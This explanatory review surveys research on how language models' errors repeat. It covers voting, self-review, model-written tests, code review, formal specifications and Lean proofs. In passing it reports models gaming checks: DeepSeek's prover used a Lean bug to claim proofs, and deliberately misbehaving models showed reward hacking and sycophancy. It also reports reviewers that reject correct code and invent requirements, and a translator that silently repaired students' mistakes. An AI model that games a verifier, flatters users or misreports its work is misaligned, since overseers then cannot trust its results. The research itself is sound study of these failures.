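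That Llama model is also five times as large, so it may have known more of the answers. A comparison of second models for checking Qwen2.5-7B suggests that how much the second model knows matters more than how different it is from the first. Qwen2.5-7B's own activations gave an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised it to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of that size raised it to 0.845. The 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879, and Qwen2.5-72B raised it to 0.869. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave no weight to the 7B model's activations.

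Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes self-consistent errors. They suggest that the errors may come from misconceptions common in the training data or from biases introduced in the later stages of training.

### Wrong answers with reasoning on and off

Voting works when wrong answers scatter, so it matters whether reasoning mode changes how much they scatter. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, studied this with two Qwen3 models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Each model has the same parameters in both modes, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in size and training as well. The study also included four other models for comparison. It collected eight samples for each of 1,171 problems in each set-up, or 74,944 in total.

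Its main measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn from the same problem are identical. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

For example, suppose six of eight answers are wrong. Four of the six are "12", one is "15" and one is "20". The four identical answers contribute 4 × 3 = 12, the other two contribute nothing, and the denominator is 6 × 5 = 30. The index is 12/30, or 0.4. It would be 0 if all six differed and 1 if all six were identical.

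| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science, four options) | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.59 | 0.77 |

These figures are for the 32-billion-parameter model, but the index also rose on all five tests for the 8-billion-parameter model. Because reasoning mode gets more problems right, the problems it still gets wrong might just be the ones that tend to produce one particular wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

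Althoubi concludes that reasoning concentrates errors, but the index may be rising because reasoning removes slips and leaves misunderstandings, which would be less worrying. In the example above, suppose reasoning corrects the "15" and the "20" and leaves the four answers of "12" alone. The index rises from 0.4 to 1, although "12" is no more common than before. The model is now right four times out of eight instead of two, and the vote goes from a loss to a tie. Using only problems with errors in both modes doesn't rule this out, because the number of errors can still differ. This explanation would fit the geometry results, where more reasoning helped when steps remained to be done but did little to correct a wrong starting assumption.

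Reasoning also leaves fewer problems for a vote to get wrong. When most of the samples are right, the vote is almost always right too. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from an average of 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on. These include problems with no right samples, which a vote cannot get right. On all such problems, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference is in the direction Althoubi predicted, but it could be due to chance.

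The two effects roughly cancel. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others, which looks like a large difference. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time and had less to gain. If $\text{acc}_1$ is the accuracy of one sample and $\text{acc}_8$ the accuracy of the vote, the share of the possible gain that voting achieved is

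$$\frac{\text{acc}_8 - \text{acc}_1}{1 - \text{acc}_1}$$

This was about 25% in both groups, so Althoubi withdrew the claim that voting helps ordinary models three times as much.

Despite the paper's title, agreement still predicted correctness well in this study. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, agreement had an AUROC of 0.92 with reasoning on and 0.95 with it off. On the other four tests, the figures were 0.81 and 0.87, respectively. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to confident votes, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and test was significantly better than simple counting.

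### How much agreement is worth as evidence

Agreement looks much less useful in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from three versions of GPT-4.1, using questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, for a total of 265,000 samples. The rank correlation between how often a model's samples agreed and whether its majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

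The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, where each "result" is one participant's 50 samples for one question.

| Model | Majority answer wrong, all results | Results with at least 80% agreement | Majority answer wrong at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

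The full GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini version on the same questions. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below its overall error rate of 52%.

Agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right when it is much more common among right answers than wrong ones, so it is weak evidence from a model that nearly always agrees with itself. The table implies that GPT-4.1 reached 80% agreement on about 83% of the results it got right and 71% of those it got wrong. That level of agreement therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 83/71, or about 1.2, which raises the probability from 48% to 52%. For the mini version reasoning step by step, the figures are about 73% and 39%, so agreement multiplies the odds by about 1.9.

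Some of the agreement came from the position of the options rather than their content, so a model can answer "C" fifty times partly because of where C is listed. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer kept the same content in every order only 35% of the time. Both models tested chose option D less often than they should have, regardless of its content.

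Models from different companies can also agree on a wrong answer. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the same 46 questions. Both were wrong on 14 of them, and on 10 of those 14 they chose the same wrong option, when about 5 would be expected by chance. This result isn't comparable with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong and gave them just three wrong options to choose from, while Tan and colleagues used open questions and included those that the second model got right. A second model can be a useful check because it is often right where the first is wrong, even if the two tend to make the same mistake when both fail.

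There are good reasons not to rely on Ding's exact numbers. The participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used or when. Ding reran part of the study with known versions, and GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini version did, with the same accuracy. But the rerun had only 48 questions, too few to confirm that GPT-4.1's agreement with itself was a worse guide to whether it was right. Some of the GPQA answers may also be mislabelled, which would make a consistent model look confidently wrong. The main study included no reasoning models, and a small test of Claude models gave mixed results, with Sonnet 4.6 wrong on 20% of the questions where it agreed with itself strongly and Opus 4.7 wrong on 36%.

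Ding did find one good use for agreement, which is deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples converged on an answer used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with the same error rate.

### Models that approve their own work

In many automated systems, a model checks its own output, as when a coding agent writes a change to a program and then reviews it. Generator-evaluator consistency matters in such systems, and Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured it in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*.

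The researchers started from a benchmark question and asked the model to name the concept behind it. They then asked it to produce something with a stated property and, in a separate query, to judge or use the result. They ran twelve such tests. In one, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the new question. In another, it gives a right answer with a deliberately incomplete explanation, then judges whether the explanation is incomplete. The study covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

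Some of these tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted for chance. If $p$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_0$ the rate that guessing would give, the score is

$$\frac{p - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the "none of the above" test 77% of the time. Guessing among five options would pass 20% of the time, so its score, corrected for guessing, was (0.77 − 0.20)/0.80, or 0.71. The same 77% on a yes-or-no test would score only 0.54. A score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and a negative score means it did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.23 on a test that asked it to list true attributes of an example, because it rejected its own lists more often than it accepted them.

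Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether more consistent models are also more reliable. They took medical scenarios in which physicians had confirmed a model's mistake and measured how often each of the ten models made the same mistake. The more consistent models made more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on medical exam questions. The fitted coefficient was 1.116 on a log-odds scale, so a model that scored 0.1 higher on consistency had about 12% higher odds of making the same mistake. They call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want consistent models for automated work.

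The link between consistency and error holds across models but not within a single model. The analysis had 440 data points, each pairing a model with a medical concept. When Mancoridis and Hitzig let each model have its own overall error rate, the coefficient fell to 0.147, indistinguishable from zero. So a model that is more consistent about seizures than about asthma is not more likely to get seizures wrong.

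The evidence therefore comes from ten models rather than 440 separate cases. With ten unrelated points, chance alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.63, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Mancoridis and Hitzig report a p-value of 0.036 after allowing for the grouping by model, but such corrections are unreliable with only ten groups. Any other trait that differs between the ten models could also explain the link.

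One possible explanation is a tendency to answer yes. In ten of the twelve tests, the consistent reply to the checking question is "yes", so a model that approves of everything would score perfectly on those ten. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency. An uncritical model would plausibly also let more medical errors through.

Thoroughness may also explain the link, which became much weaker when the researchers left out the test with the incomplete explanation. A model that explains everything fully, even when told to leave a gap, will fail that test if it then correctly judges its explanation to be complete. Such a model might also leave fewer safety warnings out of its medical advice, a common mistake in the collection. Its thoroughness would then cause it both to count as inconsistent and to make fewer mistakes, even if consistency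 had no effect on mistakes.

The study is a good reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency, but it gives no reason to think that making a particular model less consistent would make it safer.

### The case for training models to be consistent

Pres and colleagues, who want developers to add a consistency term to training, point out that many failures show up only when someone compares answers. Suppose a model tells a supporter of a policy that it worked and an opponent that it failed. Each answer may look reasonable alone, but together they show that the model is telling people what they want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy. One of the methods that Pres and colleagues describe is to maximize

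$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is an ordinary training objective based on known answers or rewards, $\phi$ is the consistency score described earlier, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts.

The first term is essential because a model that answers that the conference lasts seven days, however the question is asked, gets the best possible score from $\phi$ even if that is wrong. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model could satisfy $\phi$ with answers so cautious that they never contradict anything, and they recommend against training on consistency alone. They don't want perfectly consistent models, and they accept that consistency may reduce flexibility somewhat.

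Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. In most of the methods, the model generates its own training examples, for instance by picking the most confident of several answers. The training usually reduced reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well) and a broad tendency to give harmful advice. But it usually made sycophancy worse, with only 12% to 42% of runs reducing it, depending on the method.

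The sycophantic models had learned from examples in which the model confirmed a user's correct arithmetic. They also confirmed wrong arithmetic, such as a claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). Africa and Mani's explanation is that consistency training removes intermittent faults and strengthens stable ones. Majority voting has much the same effect on answers. Africa and Mani also prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to have it, and less common if they are less likely to have it.

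That explanation doesn't cover everything they found. Much of the reduction in the unstable faults also appeared when they trained a model on its own outputs without selecting the consistent ones. They planted the faults in models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to commercial systems.

These findings conflict with the proposal less than they seem to. Pres and colleagues cite the sycophancy result themselves, and the methods that made sycophancy worse mostly lacked the known answers that Pres and colleagues want to include. Nobody in this debate thinks that a consistent model must be right. Mancoridis and Hitzig compare finished models, while Pres and colleagues discuss how to change one. In the studies of voting, a model answers the same question many times. Pres and colleagues mostly care about whether its answers to different questions fit together,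 which is a harder test and can catch mistakes that voting misses.

The disagreement is about which answer survives when training removes a contradiction. If a model says that the conference lasts seven days but lists eight dates, training could correct the number or delete a date. Pres and colleagues expect the known answers in the first term to keep the model close to the truth. Africa and Mani's results suggest that the more stable answer tends to survive, whether or not it is true. When developers have the right answers, the first term can determine which answer survives. But consistency is most attractive as a training signal when nobody has the right answers, and then the first term can't directly determine this.

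Training for consistency also makes a model harder to check. Valentin and colleagues found that ranking models by how often each model's programs disagreed with one another gave almost the same order as ranking them by their actual errors, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. They propose using disagreement to compare models when no reference solutions exist. If developers trained models to write the same program every time, the disagreements would disappear whether or not the errors did, and the ranking would no longer be a good guide to the errors. Checks that use relations the training didn't cover would remain more useful.

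## When one model writes the specification, the program and the tests

Programmers can run tests, a check that doesn't depend on a model agreeing with itself. A test pairs an input with the output the program should give. Passing is good evidence that the program meets the requirement if the person who wrote the test worked out that output from the requirement, without looking at the program. Two people have then read the requirement separately, and the test misses a misreading only if both make it.

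If the programmer and the tester each have a 1 in 20 chance of a particular misreading, and the chances are independent, both make it 1 time in 400. If the tester instead copies the expected outputs from the program, the misreading gets through every time the programmer makes it, which is 1 time in 20. With real readers, the rate falls somewhere between the two, because wording that confuses one reader tends to confuse the other.

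When a coding agent writes the specification, the program and the tests in one session, all three may rest on a single reading of the request. Suppose a shop wants 10% off orders of £100 or more, and the model takes this to mean "over £100". It writes a specification with that rule, a program that follows it, and four tests.

| Order | Output the test expects | Program's output | What the shop wants |
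|---|---|---|---|
| £99 | £99 | £99 | £99 |
| £100 | £100 | £100 | £90 |
| £101 | £90.90 | £90.90 | £90.90 |
| £200 | £180 | £180 | £180 |

All four tests pass, including one for an order of exactly £100, the case a careful reviewer would look for. The specification, the program and the tests share the same error, so comparing them with each other won't reveal it. Someone has to check them against what the shop asked for.

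### Tests that record what the code does

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse tests are at catching faults when the model writing them has already seen the program. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten programs for each task in three standard sets. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong program whose fault was hardest to expose and asked the model that wrote it for tests. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the wrong program and passed on a correct one.

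Tests the model wrote in the same conversation as the program caught about 14% of the faults, while tests it wrote in a fresh conversation, seeing only the task description, caught about 25%. Once a model had seen the code, it hardly used the description. Tests written from both caught only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 could see the code and was told to question and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789 tests but caught fewer faults than with the 4,374 it wrote from the description alone. The tests ran about the same share of the program's lines in both cases, and those written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently. The tests written with the code in view probably missed faults because they expected the wrong outputs, as when a test tries an order of exactly £100 and records £100 as the right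 price.

Even 25% is low. The researchers chose hard faults, and the tester was still the same model. A fresh conversation removes the influence of the earlier code, but it doesn't correct a misreading that the model makes every time.

The problem is worse for regression tests, which record what a program does now so that programmers notice if a later change breaks it. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three open-source projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and had a model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct version. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions.

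Results in practice are probably worse than those figures suggest, because standard tools keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. On the other hand, the model was given only the old code and the faulty new code, with no statement of what the change was for.

Between 83% and 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their faults after several later changes to the projects. When a programmer repairs such a fault, the test fails, so the repair seems to have broken something.

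### Test suites with the same blind spots

Writing more tests helps less than one might expect. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 programming-contest problems and an average of about 37 wrong human submissions for each. They had three open models, including DeepSeek-V3, write 50 tests per problem. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong submissions, and caught all of them on fewer than 10% of the problems. The models' own solutions did much better on these tests than on the contests' official ones.

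That last result could just mean that the tests were easy. Ma and colleagues also found that models' mistakes cluster while people's are spread out, and that tests built mainly from model output missed far more human bugs than model bugs. So these tests covered a narrow range of errors, roughly the range that models produce, and weren't especially likely to miss the models' own errors. They did miss some model errors, though. Among model-written solutions that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, another site's tests rejected 20% on medium problems and 40% on hard ones.

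Narrow tests overlap, which limits what a large number of them can do. If any two tests have correlation $\rho$ in whether they expose a bug, then $n$ tests are worth only about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a bug. Fifty independent tests would expose it 99.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, those fifty are worth about 8.5 independent tests and expose it about 59% of the time. Even an unlimited number would only reach about 65%.

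Ma and colleagues got better results by giving the model correct and incorrect solutions written by people. Its tests then caught 90.6% of the wrong solutions, but they caught every known wrong solution for only about a third of the problems.

### Models that review code against a requirement

In Jin and Chen (2026), *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, the main problem was that models rejected too many correct programs. Five models received a requirement and a program, and had to answer whether the program met the requirement. Each task had a correct program and a version with a bug. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, while others also asked the model to explain and fix anything it rejected. The table shows the results on HumanEval.

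| Reviewer | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted, verdict only | Faulty code accepted, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 49% | 7% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 84% | 17% | 6% |

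GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs when the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. If 10 of 100 programs were faulty, it would reject all 10 and about 66 of the 90 correct ones, so only 13% of its rejections would be right. With the prompt that asked only for a verdict, 29% would be right.

The longer prompt asked for the verdict first, so the model hadn't yet written an explanation that could mislead it. Just asking for an explanation seems to have been enough to mislead it. In nearly half of the wrong rejections that came with reasons, the model claimed that the program's logic was flawed, and in another 14% it added a requirement that nobody had stated.

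Some of these rejections may be reasonable. MBPP, another set in the study, includes vague tasks like the one about the "maximum" of a mixed list. A reviewer who reads that request in the ordinary way would reject the official solution.

An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), offers a possible fix. When GPT-4o had to describe what the code should do, then what it does, and then compare the two, it recognised 85% of the correct HumanEval programs instead of 52%. But this test included only correct programs, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. The later paper also reports a higher baseline, with GPT-4o recognising 74% of correct HumanEval programs under the verdict-only prompt.

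Models can also lean towards approval. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had properties such as always finishing. They passed programs that lacked the property 1,069 times and rejected programs that had it 148 times. The most common reason was that they overlooked the specific inputs that cause the failure. Neither kind of study tests for the mistake in the discount example, where the reviewer misreads the requirement.

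### Specifications that a computer can check

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do. Software called a verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies the specification for every input, whereas tests try only a few. In the language Dafny, for instance, a programmer can write a postcondition, a condition that the output must always meet.

Formal verification rules out many bugs but not misreadings of the requirements. If a discount should apply to orders of £100 or more, but the postcondition gives it only to orders over £100, the verifier will accept a program that charges the wrong price for an order of exactly £100.

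A specification can also be too weak to rule out incorrect programs. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose postcondition only requires the result to be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 passes, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote Dafny programs for the HumanEval tasks, using a method from earlier research. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so acceptance was weak evidence that a program did what the task asked. The verifier still checked some things, such as whether each program finishes, and most of the programs were correct. The examples in the prompt had no postconditions either, so the omission reflects the method more than the model's ability.

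Vempaty and colleagues also built a stricter system that ties every proof to a separate specification, but some of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests: 11.5% on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. Some of those failures may come from the translation into another programming language or from the tests themselves. Of the programs in the second set that passed both the verifier and the tests, only 41% had a specification that also passed checks against known right and wrong answers. So a correct program can easily have a poor specification, which would fail to catch a bug that someone introduces later.

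Hillel Wayne, who teaches programmers to write formal specifications, makes a related criticism in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026). One project he examined had a rule that the system accepts an imported data file if its policy allows unsigned files or if the file has a signature. The model wrote two properties to check: that the system refuses an unsigned file when the policy forbids them, and that it accepts a signed file. Both follow logically from the rule, so checking them can reveal a typing error in the rule but not whether the rule is a good one. The specification also didn't run, so apparently nobody had tried it.

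Wayne calls these "obvious properties" and reports seeing them in almost every formal specification that AI writes. The properties worth having are subtle ones, which fail because two processes act at once or because of a mistake several steps earlier. Wayne and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good subtle property, even with explicit instructions.

This is one expert's experience of a few projects, and Wayne warned in March 2026 that the post might be out of date by June. In one counterexample, an engineer with long experience of specifications got a model to write a much more complex property, but the engineer's system already had a full specification in another language, which may explain much of that success.

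People write weak specifications too. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that researchers disabled a safeguard against duplicate requests in a formally verified system, and the system still passed verification.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematicians use similar tools. In Lean, the most popular one for AI-written proofs, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. If the kernel works correctly and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. This is true for proofs of any length, whether a person or a model wrote them. The kernel doesn't check that the statement means what its author intended, or that an accompanying proof in English is correct.

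In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that fills 175,187 files. A critic pointed out that the proof defines one geometric condition as "true", so everything satisfies it, and concluded that the proof was empty. Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the files, which took 52 hours, and confirmed that the condition is trivial but not that the proof is empty. A trivial step adds nothing to a proof, but it does not stop the conclusion from following from the other steps.

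A trivial condition in the theorem itself would also matter, so Schiller checked for one. The statement is the standard one from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the proof uses only the library's three usual axioms. Schiller also wrote the hypothesis out in full instead of using its name, and Lean accepted that version too. To know what the files prove, a reader therefore only has to understand one short statement and the definitions it uses.

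Errors in such statements are common and easy to miss. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a theorem from calculus, that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, a closed and bounded one) reaches a maximum:

- The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point.
- Another version omits that requirement. It is false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum.
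- A third version changes the order of the claim. It says that for every point, some point is at least as high. This is true of any function at all, since each point is as high as itself.

The kernel would never accept a proof of the false version, so failing to prove it gives some warning. The kernel would immediately accept a proof of the trivial version, and someone who read only the theorem's name would think Lean had confirmed the calculus theorem.

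In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched for such errors in five collections of problems used to score theorem-proving models. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the collections. A computer could confirm the fault in 398 of these, but half of those came from one collection that had declared some of its problems as axioms, which a model can "prove" just by citing them. Other faults came from Lean's unusual arithmetic, in which 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers and dividing by zero gives zero.

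A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a real proof and without a check by the kernel. DeepSeek's prover relied on the bug in at least three of the proofs it claimed. Lean's developers have since fixed it, but a model rewarded for accepted proofs will tend to find such loopholes.

Experts also make mistakes in formal statements. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) reports correcting 291 of its 7,559 statements, which include many unsolved problems. One disputed case is a problem of Paul Erdős that an AI system solved in 2025. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the system exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement had an unnecessary assumption, but the proof didn't use it. Both could be right if the English version was already easier than the problem Erdős had in mind.

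**The written proof can differ from the checked one.** In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to turn their short proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$ into Lean. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives −1 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, so Lean confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

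Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up. One estimate in the written paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. They accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct, but argue that readers still need to check the written paper because it may contain wrong steps that Lean never checked.

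The theorem itself is well protected against a misreading because OpenAI used the formal statement that *Formal Conjectures* had already published, with only technical changes. Other people had therefore decided what counted as a solution before OpenAI announced one, so the statement is independent of the solution in the same way that a test written from the requirement is independent of the program.

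Silent corrections also happen in teaching. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts found that the system distorted 2% of the correct steps but 19% of the incorrect ones. One main cause was that it kept revising its translation until Lean accepted it, which sometimes repaired the student's mistake. The other was that it turned some vague or trivial steps into stronger claims than the student seemed to intend.

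### Which remedies work

The best-supported remedy is to have the model write tests from the requirement alone, without seeing the code. Konstantinou and colleagues compared this directly with the usual order, in which the code comes first, and it caught more faults with all five models. Even with vaguer task descriptions, it led to better tests than a full description with the code attached. It requires only a new conversation, but it can't correct a misreading that the model makes every time it reads the description.

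The evidence for using a different model as the reviewer is weaker. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in five short programs by breaking rules from specialist fields, then asked four AI tools to review each program five times without a specification. The table shows how many of the five reviews caught each bug.

| Rule that the program broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
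| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel bug swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. All five of Claude's reviews defended the swapped times as the official rule, and only Gemini caught the mistake. So a second model can help when it has information that the first lacks, as in the research on detecting repeated errors. But no model caught the medical coding bug, and five planted bugs are far too few to estimate how often a second reviewer would help. Tests that stated the rules caught every bug, though their author knew where the bugs were.

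A model that reviews formal statements can also raise too many false alarms. In a test by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were right. Its warnings may still be useful if an expert has time to check each one.

Another remedy is for programmers to add a small bug to the program, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests are too weak. *DafnyCert* applies this idea to formal specifications. It looks for altered programs that still pass verification and runs them to see whether they behave differently from the original. This would expose the postcondition that accepts any result of zero or more, and Wayne's obvious properties might fail a similar test.

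Mutation testing, which checks whether the tests fail when the program is altered, doesn't expose a specification that is precise but wrong. For example, a discount may be meant for orders of £100 or more, but the model writes the specification, program and tests for orders over £100. If someone changes the program to "£100 or more", the test for an order of exactly £100 fails, which makes the tests look strong even though the altered program is correct.

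A person who knows what they want can settle that question. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) mentions a tool called TiCoder that asks users for feedback to clarify what a program should do. In the formal mathematics of *AI4SLT* (2026), three false statements survived several rounds of a model's own review before a person found them by constructing counterexamples. These are a few cases, not a controlled comparison, but a person can supply new information about the intention, which the other remedies can't.

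Choosing what to ask is difficult. A model won't ask about an ambiguity it hasn't detected, and few people will read hundreds of tests. Reviewers may also approve a test that demands too much, such as one that requires a sorting program to keep people with the same surname in their original order, even though nobody cares about that order.

Deliberately breaking the program could help to choose which questions to ask. The two versions of the discount program give different prices only for an order of exactly £100, so the tool could show the shop that order and ask whether it should cost £90 or £100. The shop could answer without reading the specification, the program or the tests. None of these studies tested this combination.

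## Whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes

Researchers often test language models that are already old. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 published evaluations and found that the median model had been out for 15.6 months when the evaluation appeared. An accurate study of an older model can therefore mislead people about the models they use now.

Newer models could make fewer errors, a smaller share of their errors could be coherent and repeated, or their errors could be easier to notice. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others. Suppose an old model gets 30 questions in 100 wrong, and on 8 of them it gives the same wrong answer every time. A newer model gets only 10 wrong, including the same 8 repeated errors. Repeated errors now make up 80% of all errors, up from 27%. The newer model makes fewer mistakes, but asking again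 is much less likely to reveal the ones it does make.

### Fewer errors, but more willingness to guess

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared smaller and larger models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition and anagrams. The early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The larger and more heavily trained models got more questions right, but they avoided fewer of them and gave plausible wrong answers more often. People who checked the answers often missed the errors on difficult questions.

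Many well-known failures of language models have become less common. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 22 of the effects had largely disappeared, 17 were weaker, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger. Newer models mostly no longer miscount letters, lose facts in the middle of a long document, or abandon a correct answer when challenged. In 2023, 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake, but GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any when given the same prompts.

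That is real progress, though the sample probably makes it look larger than it is. Developers hear about widely cited failures and can train against them, but few people have asked a model rarer questions, such as how to glue two irregular tetrahedra together. Some problems had lessened but not disappeared, including invented software packages and false statements about niche subjects.

Guessing hasn't declined steadily, but it can change a lot between models. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. When the older o4-mini didn't get a question right, it had nearly always guessed, whereas GPT-5-mini had usually declined to answer, so the trend that Zhou and colleagues saw is reversible.

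The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the same thing on its own set of factual questions, AA-Omniscience, and calls it the hallucination rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra and Opus ran at maximum effort and Carbon at high effort, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

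Of the questions Astra didn't answer correctly, it answered 59% wrongly instead of declining. That isn't the share of all its answers that are wrong. A model that gets 95 questions in 100 right and guesses wrongly on the other five has a rate of 100%, but gives only five wrong answers. A model that gets 40 right, guesses wrongly on six and declines 54 has a rate of 10%, but gives six wrong answers. The rate therefore doesn't show how often a model lacks the answer. It also has little to do with misread requests, where the model usually doesn't detect that anything is missing.

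These four models are all from the current generation, so comparing them can't show a trend over time. The results do show that recent models don't always respond "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

### Correcting a user who was right

*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a blog study, found a coherent error in one model and tested its successor with the same message. The study concerns an episode of the American sitcom *Seinfeld*. Jerry is too embarrassed to admit that he watches the soap opera *Melrose Place*, so the police officer he is dating gives him a lie-detector test. His friend George, a habitual liar, gives him the advice quoted in the study's title.

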